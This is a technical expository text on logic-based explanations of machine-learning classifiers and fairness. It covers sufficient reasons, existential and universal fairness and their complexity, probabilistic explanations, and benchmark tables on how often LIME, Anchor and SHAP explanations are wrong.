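Ignatiev and colleagues define a standard for each argument. A decision is *existentially fair* if at least one of its sufficient reasons is fair, and *universally fair* if all of them are. The refusal is existentially fair because {unemployed} is a fair reason, but it is not universally fair because {woman} is an unfair one. By the theorem about decisions, a decision is existentially fair exactly when it is unbiased, so the bank is claiming that this decision is unbiased.

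Her only contrastive explanation is {employment, sex}, because she would have to change both to get the loan. In these terms, a decision is existentially fair if no contrastive explanation consists entirely of protected features, and universally fair if none contains any protected feature.

Each standard has some merit. If the bank removed the rule about women, it would still refuse this applicant, so the unfair rule did not change the outcome for her. But if she found a job, the model would still refuse her, and her sex would then be the only reason. By the theorem about classifiers, the reason {woman} also implies that the model makes a biased decision somewhere. In this example, the proof leads to an employed woman, whom the model refuses, and an employed man, to whom it lends.

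Cooper and Bousdira return to both definitions in 2026 and say that the choice between them depends on the application. Existential fairness helps a person decide whether to appeal, because it shows whether a different sex would have changed the result. Universal fairness is more useful to a regulator, because any failure of it shows that the rule is biased.

### When every decision has to be fair

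The two standards come apart only for single decisions. Applied to every decision a classifier can make, they are equivalent to each other and to an older criterion, *fairness through unawareness*. Its usual wording is that the decision process must not explicitly use protected features. Ignatiev and colleagues replace this with a condition on what the classifier does:

∀x, y ∈ F: (x_N = y_N) → κ(x) = κ(y)

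Instances with the same unprotected features must get the same decision. A model can contain a protected feature and still meet this condition. Capdevielle and Cifuentes analyse a formula with four clauses, two of which contain the same feature, negated in one and not in the other. Those two clauses are otherwise identical, so the feature never affects the result. If that feature were sex, it would appear in the formula, but no decision would depend on it.

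Ignatiev and colleagues prove that fairness through unawareness holds exactly when all of a classifier's decisions are universally fair. If fairness through unawareness fails, two instances agree on N but get different classes. The decisions on them are then biased, so every sufficient reason for either decision contains a protected feature, and neither decision is universally fair. Conversely, if some decision is not universally fair, one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. The three steps above turn that reason into two instances that agree on N but get different classes, so fairness through unawareness fails.

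The theorem about decisions gives the same result for existential fairness. If every decision has a fair reason, no decision is biased, so the condition holds. Conversely, if the condition holds, every decision has a fair reason. A bank that guaranteed a fair reason for every possible applicant, not just this one, would therefore have to drop the rule about women. Cooper and Bousdira show that these equivalences can fail when constraints link protected features to unprotected ones.

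### Which reason the applicant sees

An explanation tool that runs the deletion algorithm returns a single reason, and for Lisa that reason depends on the order of the tests. The algorithm starts with all four of her values.

| Order of tests | Features dropped | Features kept | Reason shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, town, grades, exam | sex, town | grades, exam | {G, E} |
| Exam, sex, grades, town | exam, sex | grades, town | {G, R} |

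When the algorithm considers the exam first, it can drop the exam because good grades and a rich home town still guarantee admission. It must then keep the town. Both orders produce true sufficient reasons, so depending on the order, Lisa sees either an explanation with nothing objectionable in it or one that refers to her home town.

{G, E} proves that her decision is unbiased, since one fair reason is enough for that, but it doesn't show whether the classifier is biased. {G, R} proves that the classifier is biased but doesn't show whether her decision is, because she can't tell from this reason alone whether a fair one also exists. Bob could receive the same kind of explanation, and his decision has no fair reason.

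A company can exploit this without giving a false explanation. If it always tests protected features first, only people who received biased decisions will see a protected feature in their explanation. The bank in the loan dispute would tell the woman that it refused her because she is unemployed. Ignatiev and colleagues note that earlier research had shown how explanations can be used to fake fairness, though it used statistical measures of fairness.

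Reversing the order doesn't give an equally reliable way to find unfair reasons. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has savings and a job, and also to any man with a guarantor. A man with all three has two sufficient reasons, {savings, job} and {guarantor, male}. An auditor might test sex last to expose the rule about men. But if the algorithm tests the guarantor first, it drops it, because savings and a job are enough. It then has to keep savings and job, so it drops sex too. To find the unfair reason, the auditor would have to start from the right subset of features, and in a large model there may be very many to try.

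### How hard each check is

Complexity theory makes this difference precise. A yes-or-no problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. Ignatiev and colleagues observe that checking a decision for existential fairness is in coNP. The proof of a "no" answer is a set of values for the protected features that flips the decision, and running the classifier once confirms it.

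In many audits this check is easy without a solver. Bob has two yes-or-no protected features, so running the rule on four applicants is enough to check his case. With two sexes and six racial categories, it takes twelve runs. The auditor doesn't need to compute any explanation or see inside the model. The number of runs becomes a problem only when there are many protected features or some have many possible values.

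Universal fairness is harder to check because the other features vary too. The natural way to prove that it fails is to give a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature, such as {G, R} for Lisa. But to confirm that {G, R} guarantees her admission, a program has to check that no instance with those two values is rejected, which is itself a coNP problem. Ignatiev and colleagues restate the condition as follows: whenever a set S of the person's values guarantees the decision, S without its protected members must guarantee it too. Lisa's decision fails this condition because {G, R} guarantees admission but {G} doesn't.

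The full condition begins with "for every" set S and "for every" instance that agrees with the person on the unprotected part of S, followed by "there is". Deciding whether it holds is therefore in Π₂ᵖ, a class on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts problems by how often such quantifiers alternate. The class coNP, which uses a single "for every", is on the first level.

Checking that *all* of a classifier's decisions are universally fair is only in coNP, which Ignatiev and colleagues call somewhat counterintuitive. Any two instances that agree on N but get different classes are enough to show that the classifier fails this check. Such a pair doesn't show that a particular person's decision fails to be universally fair. For example, such pairs exist under the rule that admits Robin and April, but April's decision is universally fair because none of its reasons contains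 a protected feature.

Cooper and Bousdira prove that checking the whole classifier is also coNP-complete, even with a single protected feature. They take any formula written as an "or" of "ands" and build a classifier that outputs 1 whenever the protected feature is present, and otherwise outputs the value of the formula. This classifier satisfies fairness through unawareness exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem. Having few protected features therefore makes it easy to check one decision, but not the whole classifier.

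### The 2020 conjecture

In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that checking a single decision for universal fairness is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Later work on the *feature relevancy problem* settles the question. This is the problem of deciding whether a given feature appears in at least one sufficient reason for a decision. When there is only one protected feature, a decision is universally fair exactly when that feature appears in none of its sufficient reasons. Checking universal fairness is therefore at least as hard as the complement of the feature relevancy problem.

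*On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) sketches a proof that relevancy is hard for Σ₂ᵖ when the classifier is an "or" of "ands". Σ₂ᵖ is Π₂ᵖ with "yes" and "no" answers exchanged. Paolo Liberatore showed in 2005 that it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to decide whether a particular condition in a contradictory list belongs to some minimal contradictory subset. The 2021 proof turns this problem into a relevancy question by giving each condition a switch, so that a minimal set of switches that guarantees the output corresponds to a minimal contradictory subset.

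*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) extends the hardness result to random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification* (Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that relevancy is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for several families of classifiers.

The conjecture is therefore true. Checking whether a decision is universally fair is in Π₂ᵖ, as Ignatiev and colleagues proved, and it is Π₂ᵖ-hard because it is already Π₂ᵖ-hard with one protected feature. The table gives the results for classifiers in general, without constraints between features.

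| Check | One decision | Whole classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Existential fairness | in coNP | coNP-complete |
| Universal fairness | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Relevancy is easier to check for some kinds of model. Huang, Izza and colleagues show that a program can check it for a decision tree in polynomial time, because a tree has few contrastive explanations. Each path that ends in another class gives at most one candidate, the set of features on which the person fails that path's tests. The program discards any candidate that contains a smaller one.

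Suppose a tree for the original admission rule tests grades, exam, sex and town in that order and stops as soon as the outcome is certain. Two of its paths end in rejection. The first requires poor grades, and the second requires good grades, a failed exam, a female applicant and an ordinary town. Lisa differs from the first path only in her grades, and from the second in her exam result and town, so her contrastive explanations are {G} and {E, R}. Her decision is existentially fair because neither set consists entirely of protected features, but it isn't universally fair because {E, R} contains the protected feature R.

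Some models fall between trees and forests: checking a sufficient reason is easy, but searching for one that contains a given feature can be hard. Huang and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers*, prove that whenever a program can compute one explanation in polynomial time, a single call to a SAT solver decides relevancy. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, show that relevancy remains NP-hard for monotonic classifiers such as the admission rule, in which raising a feature's value can never lower the class. They also prove NP-hardness for free binary decision diagrams, which convert directly to Decision-DNNF circuits. Compiling a classifier therefore makes it quick to check whether a decision is biased, but not necessarily whether it is universally fair.

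### Searching for an unfair reason in practice

Despite the worst-case result, Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva provide a method that works well on real models. Their algorithm looks for a set X of the person's values that guarantees the decision, but no longer guarantees it if the protected feature is removed. Every sufficient reason inside X must then contain that feature, and the deletion algorithm can extract one.

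A SAT solver proposes candidates for X, and each failed candidate rules out others. For Lisa and her home town, the search could go like this:

1. The solver proposes {R}. A rich home town doesn't guarantee admission, so every later candidate must include at least one of the features left out: grades, exam or sex.
2. It proposes {G, E, R}. This guarantees admission, but so does {G, E}, so every later candidate must leave out grades or the exam.
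3. It proposes {G, R}. This guarantees admission and {G} doesn't, so the search ends with an unfair reason.

If the solver runs out of candidates, no reason contains the feature. When there are several protected features, the auditor can run the search once for each. The decision is universally fair if none of these searches finds a reason containing a protected feature.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on random forests of 100 trees trained on 18 public data sets with an average of 21.5 features. For each forest they ran up to 200 queries, each with an instance and a feature picked at random. On a laptop, the average time per data set was between 0.1 and 6.9 seconds when the answer was "yes", and between 0.1 and 62 seconds when it was "no". None of the queries timed out. The two general-purpose solvers for quantified formulas that they tried did much worse. On the data set with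 the most features, neither solver answered any query within the limit of 20 minutes per query.

A "no" answer usually takes longer because the solver has to rule out every candidate. On one data set of chess endgames, it averaged 285 proposals for a "yes" and 11,261 for a "no". Confirming that a decision is universally fair will therefore generally take more computation than finding an unfair reason for it.

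On 16 of the 18 data sets, the chosen feature appeared in some sufficient reason in more than half of the queries. The features were chosen at random, so the queries did not test fairness, but the results suggest that universal fairness is a demanding standard. If protected features behave like the others, a forest that receives them as inputs will often have an unfair reason for a decision, including for decisions that would stay the same whatever the person's race or sex.

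## How are the sufficiency and the size of an explanation measured?

A sufficient reason must hold for every instance that matches it, so a few rare exceptions can make it much longer. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, give the example of a loan approval that might take six facts about the applicant to guarantee: account age, citizenship, income, debt relative to income, length of credit history and time in employment. Income and debt relative to income might be enough for 98 per cent of the applicants who match on those two facts. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it leaves out citizenship, which a fairness auditor may want to know about.

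### Sufficiency as a probability

A probabilistic explanation has to hold for most matching instances instead of all of them. Pick an instance z at random from some distribution D. A set of features S is *δ-sufficient* for the decision on x if

Pr(κ(z) = κ(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ

The left-hand side is the probability that z gets the same class as x, given that z matches x on the features in S. If δ is 1 and every instance has a nonzero probability of being selected, this definition is equivalent to the exact one. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) calls sets that meet this condition "δ-relevant" and describes anchors as another special case.

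Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give every instance the same weight. The probability is then the fraction of matching instances that get x's class. For Bob, who has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich town, some of the fractions are:

| Bob's values held fixed | Matching instances | Admitted | Sufficiency |
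|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 7 | 0.44 |
| {M, R} | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| {G, E} | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| {G} | 8 | 7 | 0.875 |
| {G, M} | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| {G, R} | 4 | 4 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.85, {G} qualifies as an explanation of Bob's admission and includes neither protected feature, even though the admission is biased. The theorem that a decision with one fair reason is unbiased therefore holds only for exact reasons.

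Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a college admits applicants with good grades if they are male or have at least one of nine achievements. Among applicants with good grades, the college rejects only one of the 1,024 combinations of the other ten features, a woman with none of the achievements. For a man with none of the achievements, good grades are 99.9 per cent sufficient, although the college would have rejected a woman with the same record.

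Other methods look for the most reliable set of at most k features. If k is 1, the best choice for Bob is {G}. If k is 2, {G, M} and {G, R} have no exceptions, so the explanation will include a protected feature. A limit chosen for readability can therefore determine whether Bob finds out that his sex or town mattered.

### The choice of distribution

The probability also depends on how common each kind of instance is. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, distinguish general distributions from two kinds that are common in practice: those with independent features, and empirical distributions, which come from a data set.

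A distribution that reflects real applicants can hide more discrimination than a uniform one. Suppose women make up a tenth of applicants to Bob's college, and everything else stays evenly split and independent. Among people with good grades, the share who failed the exam, are female and come from an ordinary town falls from 1/8 to 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/40. Good grades are now 97.5 per cent sufficient for Bob's admission. The rule has not changed and still rejects Nancy, but there are fewer people like her to count as exceptions. If the college had discouraged women from applying, the explanation that omits sex would look more reliable.

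Koriche and colleagues use distributions centred on the person. The weight of an instance is proportional to e^(−σd), where d is the number of features on which it differs from the person and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Setting σ to 0 gives the uniform distribution. Nancy differs from Bob in two features, so her weight falls quickly as σ increases, and the sufficiency of {G} rises from 87.5 per cent at σ = 0 to about 94.7 per cent at σ = 1 and 98.7 per cent at σ = 2. A distribution concentrated near the person is therefore poorly suited to detecting bias that appears only when several protected features change together.

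Correlated features can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who has a job and to nobody else. The data contain equal numbers of men and women, and 95 per cent of the men and half of the women have jobs. Being male is then 95 per cent sufficient for an employed man's loan, while knowing nothing about the applicant is 72.5 per cent sufficient. With a threshold of 0.9, {male} is therefore a valid explanation from which nothing can be dropped, although the bank's rule doesn't use sex. This can't happen when features are independent, because a feature that the rule doesn't use then has no effect on the probability.

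Uniform weighting counts even combinations of feature values that no real person has. *Hard to Explain* (2024) counts only instances that pass a test for belonging to the intended context, because counting the others can make an explanation misleading.

### The cost of allowing exceptions

An explanation that allows exceptions is usually harder to find than an exact one, because a solver can refute an exact explanation with one counterexample, while checking a probability requires a program to count or estimate the exceptions. Koriche and colleagues cite a proof that, for neural networks, it is NP^PP-hard to decide whether some set of at most k features reaches a given threshold. NP^PP is the class of problems that a program could solve by guessing an answer and then checking it with a powerful counting procedure.

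For a decision tree, counting is easy because each branch covers a known share of the feature space. Minimal exact reasons are also easy to find. But Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal δ-sufficient set for every tree and threshold.

Adding a feature can lower the probability. Good grades alone are 87.5 per cent sufficient for Bob, but good grades and his failed exam together are only 75 per cent sufficient, because failing the exam counts against an applicant. This is a difficulty because the deletion algorithm relies on a property of exact guarantees, which always still hold when another feature is added.

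At a threshold of 0.85, the order of the tests can therefore determine whether the result is minimal. If the algorithm tests Bob's exam first, then his town, sex and grades, it keeps only {G}. If it tests his town and sex before his exam, it drops his town but keeps his sex, because {G, E} scores only 0.75. It then drops the exam and finishes with {G, M}, which is not minimal because {G} alone also passes. With exact explanations, if a protected feature is tested first and kept, no fair reason exists. Here the algorithm keeps Bob's sex even though the fair reason {G} passes the threshold.

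Repeating the tests until no more features can be removed would fix Bob's case, but not every case. In one example from Arenas and colleagues, a tree accepts five of the eight instances with three yes-or-no features, rejecting those with exactly two features present. For an instance with all three, dropping any one feature leaves a set that is only 50 per cent sufficient, but dropping all three leaves the empty set, which is 62.5 per cent sufficient. At a threshold of 62.5 per cent, an algorithm that removes one feature at a time therefore cannot remove any, even though the empty set meets the threshold.

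Arenas and colleagues show that a program can find a minimal set in polynomial time for monotone trees, in which gaining a feature can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. In the admission rule, for example, dropping values that count against an admitted applicant can only raise the probability, so a program can drop those first. After that, each further removal can only lower the probability, so deleting values one at a time works again. For trees in general, Arenas and colleagues encode the counting for a SAT solver and report that it can handle practical instances.

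Averaging sufficiency over all instances also makes minimal sets easier to find. Bassan and colleagues call a set *globally* δ-sufficient if its average sufficiency over all instances x is at least δ. Adding a feature can't lower this average, and a minimal set can be found in polynomial time for any model if the distribution is a fixed data set. Under the admission rule, grades alone have a global sufficiency of 57/64, or 89 per cent, so a set can score high on this measure too while leaving out the protected features.

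### Testing LIME, Anchor and SHAP

Most explanation tools don't check their explanations against a logical description of the model. LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs near an instance and reports the features with the largest weights. Anchor looks for a set of feature values that usually gives the same decision, and SHAP scores each feature. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used a solver to measure how often the features selected by LIME and Anchor guarantee the decision.

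In one study, researchers trained boosted-tree models on five data sets, with 50 trees per class. For each distinct instance, they counted a tool's explanation as wrong if a solver found a counterexample, and as redundant if it guaranteed the decision but would still do so with some features removed.

In one of their small examples, a model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor explains this by the animal's lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same data also lacks all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The solver's corrected explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

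*Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) adds results for SHAP. Each cell gives the percentages of wrong, redundant and correct explanations, in that order.

| Data | Instances | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 5,579 | 61.3 / 7.9 / 30.8 | 80.5 / 1.6 / 17.9 | 70.7 / 10.2 / 19.1 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 4,414 | 24.0 / 0.4 / 75.6 | 3.0 / 0.0 / 97.0 | 17.0 / 2.5 / 80.5 |
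| Recidivism (North Carolina) | 3,696 | 94.1 / 4.6 / 1.3 | 99.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 85.9 / 7.9 / 6.2 |
| Compas | 778 | 71.9 / 20.6 / 7.5 | 84.4 / 1.7 / 13.9 | 60.4 / 27.8 / 11.8 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 85.3 / 14.6 / 0.1 | 99.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 63.0 / 37.0 / 0.0 |

On four of the five data sets, most explanations from every tool were wrong. The lending data are the exception, probably because the exact explanations there average only 1.4 features, so a tool that picks the most influential feature will often be right.

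An explanation counted as wrong in this table may have as few as one exception, and Anchor does not guarantee that there are none. It reports an estimated *precision*, the share of matching instances that get the same class. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) checked that estimate on binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1, so that a logical formula can describe them exactly. The program ApproxMC3 then estimated how many instances satisfied both the formula and Anchor's conditions, and how many of those got the class in question.

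Narodytska and colleagues tested 300 instances from each of three data sets. Anchor's precision estimates averaged about 0.99. The estimates from counting were lower by an average of 0.34 on the income data, 0.25 on recidivism and 0.13 on lending. When the researchers counted only instances that differed from the original in at most half of the remaining features, the average gaps were 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08. ApproxMC3 guarantees only a loose error bound, but its errors in practice are usually a few per cent, too small to account for these gaps. Some of the disagreement could come from the distributions used, since the count gives equal weight to every permitted combination of feature values while Anchor relies on samples.

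Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues later examined whether impossible combinations caused the poor results, in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022). They extracted rules from the data, such as "husbands are married", and ignored counterexamples that broke them. They tested the three tools on decision lists (chains of if-then rules), boosted trees and binarized neural networks, using 62 versions of 24 data sets. The table gives the average percentage of explanations that guaranteed the decision, including redundant ones.

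| Tool | Decision lists, without / with rules | Boosted trees, without / with rules | Binarized networks, without / with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1 / 31.1 | 38.3 / 60.6 | 8.2 / 47.9 |
| Anchor | 24.0 / 73.9 | 13.9 / 73.0 | 6.6 / 70.1 |
| SHAP | 49.5 / 91.7 | 72.9 / 93.8 | 58.9 / 95.0 |

Many of the exceptions were therefore combinations that never occur in the data. The extracted rules held for more than 99 per cent of test cases on average, but they may still fail for a few real people. SHAP's high scores also need some caution, because Yu and colleagues turned its feature scores into a set by taking every feature that counted towards the decision, and a large set is more likely to guarantee the decision. Most of the valid explanations from all three tools contained unnecessary features.

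In 2026, Koriche and colleagues identified another problem with LIME, which is that its weighted sum often differs from the model's output for the instance it is explaining. They propose weighted sums that must match the model's output for that instance and use at most k features. Suppose a model offers someone a loan at 8 per cent interest. The explanation might be that a low debt ratio takes 3 percentage points off the rate and a short credit history adds 11, for a total of 8. In their tests, these explanations described the model's outputs for matching instances more reliably than LIME's did.

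### Finding the smallest explanation

The deletion algorithm can return a much longer reason than necessary. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a guarantor, and to anyone with savings, a job and a deposit. An applicant with all four has two sufficient reasons: {guarantor} and {savings, job, deposit}. If the algorithm tests the guarantor first, it drops that feature and returns {savings, job, deposit}.

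A program can find a smallest sufficient reason by using the hitting-set relation between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. It keeps a list of the contrastive explanations it has found and proposes a smallest set of features that shares a member with each of them. If it has found only {guarantor, savings}, it might propose {savings}. Savings alone don't guarantee the loan, so the solver returns a counterexample, which leads to another contrastive explanation, {guarantor, job}. The guarantor is the only feature in both explanations, so the program proposes {guarantor}, which does guarantee the loan. The program can stop there because only the empty set is smaller, and it shares no member with either explanation.

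Finding a smallest explanation can take exponentially many rounds. On the German Credit data, Ignatiev and colleagues needed an average of 63 seconds to find one from scratch, compared with about 8 seconds to repair a wrong explanation into a minimal one. On the Compas data, both tasks took less than a quarter of a second.

Theory also suggests that no method will be fast in every case. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for decision trees and Σ₂ᵖ-hard for random forests and neural networks. Even a small change in the model can make the problem harder. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier gives an instance the majority class of the k most similar training cases. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) shows that with yes-or-no features, deciding whether a sufficient reason of a given size exists is NP-complete for k = 1 but Σ₂ᵖ-complete for any odd k ≥ 3.

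Small contrastive explanations are often easier to find than small sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Ji give an algorithm that efficiently lists the shortest contrastive explanations for a broad class of complete reasons, including those of decision trees. For the same class, finding even one shortest sufficient reason is hard, although their algorithm for doing so was fast in tests.

### Reported sizes

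Ignatiev and colleagues compared the average size of Anchor's explanations with the exact ones for the same boosted trees.

| Data | Features | Anchor | One minimal reason | Smallest reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Compas | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German Credit | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

Anchor's explanations were short largely because they left out features needed to guarantee the decision. On the German Credit data, nearly all of them were wrong, and they had about a third as many features as the smallest exact reasons.

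The kind of model matters too. Yu and colleagues report these average sizes for smallest reasons, before they apply any rules about impossible combinations:

| Data | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Lending | 5.3 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Recidivism | 9.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Compas | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The exact explanations of decision lists were longer here than those of boosted trees on every data set, even though people usually regard decision lists as easy to read. One likely cause is that a rule low in the list applies only if all the earlier rules fail, and the explanation has to guarantee that they do. The boosted-tree figures differ slightly from those in the previous table because Yu and colleagues trained smaller models and prepared the data differently.

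The smallest contrastive explanations in the same tests averaged between 1.0 and 1.4 features. Changing a single feature was therefore enough to flip most decisions, at least when the new combination of feature values didn't have to be plausible.

### Size and coverage

With yes-or-no features, an explanation that fixes k of n features matches 2^(n−k) of the 2^n instances, so its *coverage* is 2^−k of the feature space. Bob's {G, M} covers a quarter of the space, and Nancy's {E, M, R} covers an eighth. Explanations of the same length can differ greatly in coverage when features have different numbers of values, since fixing one of six racial categories leaves a sixth of the space, while fixing one of two sexes leaves half. The share of real people who match an explanation can differ from its coverage, because that share depends on how common the combination of values is.

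An exact explanation can't cover more instances than its class contains, which limits how short it can be. The admission rule accepts seven of sixteen instances, and a one-feature reason would cover eight, so every reason for an admission needs at least two features. If a model with yes-or-no features refuses one in every hundred combinations, every exact reason for a refusal needs at least seven features, because a six-feature reason would cover one in 64. Rare outcomes therefore tend to need long explanations, whichever algorithm is used.

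Coverage also limits what one can learn from an average error. A weighted sum of k features can match the model closely on average over the whole feature space, yet most of its errors could be among the instances that match the person. Koriche and colleagues prove that the error among matching instances is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the average error. With uniform weights the factor is 2^k, the inverse of the coverage, because in the worst case all of the error falls on the matching instances. With seven features, an average error of 1 per cent gives a limit of 128 per cent, which is uninformative.

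### How long an explanation can people use?

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev and colleagues wrote that small explanations are "generally accepted" to be easier to understand. Koriche and colleagues support this with psychology research, citing George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven pieces of information in short-term memory, and later work that puts the limit at four or five when the pieces interact. They also cite experiments on machine-learning explanations that favoured shorter ones.

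By the lower standard, the smallest reasons for boosted trees on the income and Compas data are usable on average, while those on the recidivism and German Credit data are too long. The comparison is rough, because a refused borrower can reread a letter instead of keeping nine facts in mind, and because a sufficient reason is a simple list joined by "and", which may be easier than a set of interacting variables. Explanations of this general form seem to help people. Bassan and colleagues cite studies in which such explanations improved people's predictions of a model's behaviour more than feature scores did.

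An auditor has less need for a short reason, because a program can check fifteen features for protected ones as easily as three. It therefore makes sense to keep the exact reason for the audit, even if the person affected receives a shorter version.

### Does a difference in size between groups show bias?

If a model's refusals need longer explanations for women than for men, the model might be treating women differently. For example, the admission rule refuses four men and five women. All four men and four of the women have poor grades, so each has a smallest reason of size 1. The fifth woman, Nancy, has only one reason, {E, M, R}, which has size 3. With all sixteen instances weighted equally, the average size is 1 for refused men and 1.4 for refused women. The difference comes entirely from Nancy, whose refusal is biased.

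When every combination counts once, a gap between the averages for men and women proves that the rule depends on sex. If a rule does not depend on sex, two instances that differ only in sex get the same decision and have the same sufficient reasons. Each refused man therefore has a female counterpart whose refusal has a smallest reason of the same size, so the averages are equal.

Equal average explanation sizes for men and women don't prove that decisions are independent of sex. Suppose a rule accepts men with good grades and women with poor grades, and refuses everyone else. Every decision has the same single reason, {grades, sex}, so the average size is 2 for both groups, yet changing any person's sex would change the decision.

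With real applicants, even a rule that ignores sex can produce a gap between men and women in the size of the reasons. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has a job and also has savings or a guarantor. The smallest reason for refusing an applicant without a job has size 1. For an applicant with a job but neither savings nor a guarantor, it has size 2. The bank refuses 100 men and 100 women. Of the men, 80 have no job and 20 have a job but lack the other two. For the women, the numbers are reversed.

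| Refused applicants | No job (size 1) | Job, but no savings or guarantor (size 2) | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Women | 20 | 80 | 1.8 |

The gap of 0.6 is larger than the one under the admission rule, but no decision here depends on sex. The gap reflects the different circumstances of the men and women who applied. Those circumstances may matter for other reasons, such as unequal access to savings, but they don't make a decision biased in the sense used here.

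The gap caused by a biased rule can also nearly disappear in real data. If only one in a hundred of the women Bob's college refused is like Nancy and the rest have poor grades, the women's average is 1.02.

Ignatiev and colleagues and Yu and colleagues report averages over whole data sets, not separately by race or sex. A comparison between groups would need to keep approvals and refusals apart, because the rarer outcome tends to need longer explanations, and a group with more refusals could have a different overall average for that reason alone. A difference between groups can suggest which decisions to examine first, such as Nancy's. Changing the protected features and running the model again is a simpler way to find out whether a particular decision is biased.

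## Can a whole model or a data set be proved free of dependence on protected features?

An auditor can check one decision by changing the protected features and running the model again. Checking a whole model this way would mean repeating the test for every combination of the other features, and there are usually too many. A solver can cover all the combinations in one search. If it proves that changing only the protected features never changes the decision, the model does not depend on them.

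### Testing a model

A model meets fairness through unawareness unless two instances with the same unprotected features get different decisions. Ignatiev and colleagues use a solver to search for such a pair. The analyst writes the model's logical encoding twice, makes the two copies share their unprotected features, and requires their outputs to differ. For the admission rule, the solver could return Heather and Nancy, who differ only in their home towns. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, every decision the model can make is unbiased, including decisions about people who are not in any data set.

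An auditor only needs to look for pairs of instances that differ in one protected feature and get different classes. Bob and Nancy differ in two protected features, but Heather differs from Bob only in sex and from Nancy only in town. A chain of single changes like this connects any two instances that differ only in protected features. If the instances at the two ends get different classes, the class must change at some step, between two instances that differ in one protected feature. The auditor can therefore run a separate, smaller search for each protected feature.

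This shortcut doesn't work for a single decision, because the class may change further along the chain, as it does for Bob between Heather and Nancy. It also assumes that every instance in the chain is allowed. If race is coded as several yes-or-no features, a chain from "Asian" to "Hispanic" includes someone who is both or neither.

Ignatiev and colleagues ran 110 of these searches on boosted trees with 50 trees per class. The fastest took a quarter of a second and the slowest about 18 minutes.

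### Testing a data set

A data set is called *biased* here if two of its rows have the same unprotected features but different protected features and different classes. To check for this, a program groups the rows by their unprotected features and looks for a group with more than one class and more than one combination of protected values. With a hash table, the running time is proportional to the number of rows.

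If a group contains more than one class and more than one set of protected values, some two of its rows must differ in both, so the program doesn't need to compare the rows pair by pair. Two rows with different classes are such a pair if their protected values also differ. If their protected values are the same, the group contains a third row with other protected values, and that row's class must differ from the class of at least one of the first two.

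Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the test with data on when students enjoy a hike. The protected feature is gender, coded as 0 or 1.

| Student | Sunny | Windy | Classes | Exams | Gender | Enjoys hike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no | 1 | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no | 0 | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no | yes | 0 | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | no | 1 | yes |
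| 6 | yes | no | no | no | 0 | no |
| 7 | yes | no | no | no | 1 | no |
| 8 | yes | no | no | no | 0 | yes |

The first five rows pass because no two of them have the same unprotected features. Yet everyone of gender 1 enjoys the hike and nobody of gender 0 does. Two standard machine-learning packages trained on these rows produced a decision tree that tests only gender, although the rule "sunny and no classes" fits all five rows equally well. A pass therefore means that some rule that ignores gender could have produced the labels, but a model trained on the data may still use gender.

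Adding the last three rows makes the data set biased, because students 1 and 6 differ only in gender and outcome, as do students 7 and 8. But among the four students with identical unprotected features, one student of each gender enjoys the hike and one does not, so gender and enjoyment are unrelated within that group.

### Why an accurate model of biased data must be unfair

If a data set is biased, it contains two rows with the same unprotected features but different classes. A model that classifies every row correctly therefore gives different decisions to two instances that differ only in protected features, which violates fairness through unawareness.

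The result applies only to models that make no mistakes on the data. A model that misclassifies one row from each such pair can be fair. If identical rows have different labels, as students 1 and 7 do, no model can classify both correctly.

If a data set passes the test and has no contradictory rows, deleting the protected features creates no contradictions, so a model can classify every row correctly without those features.

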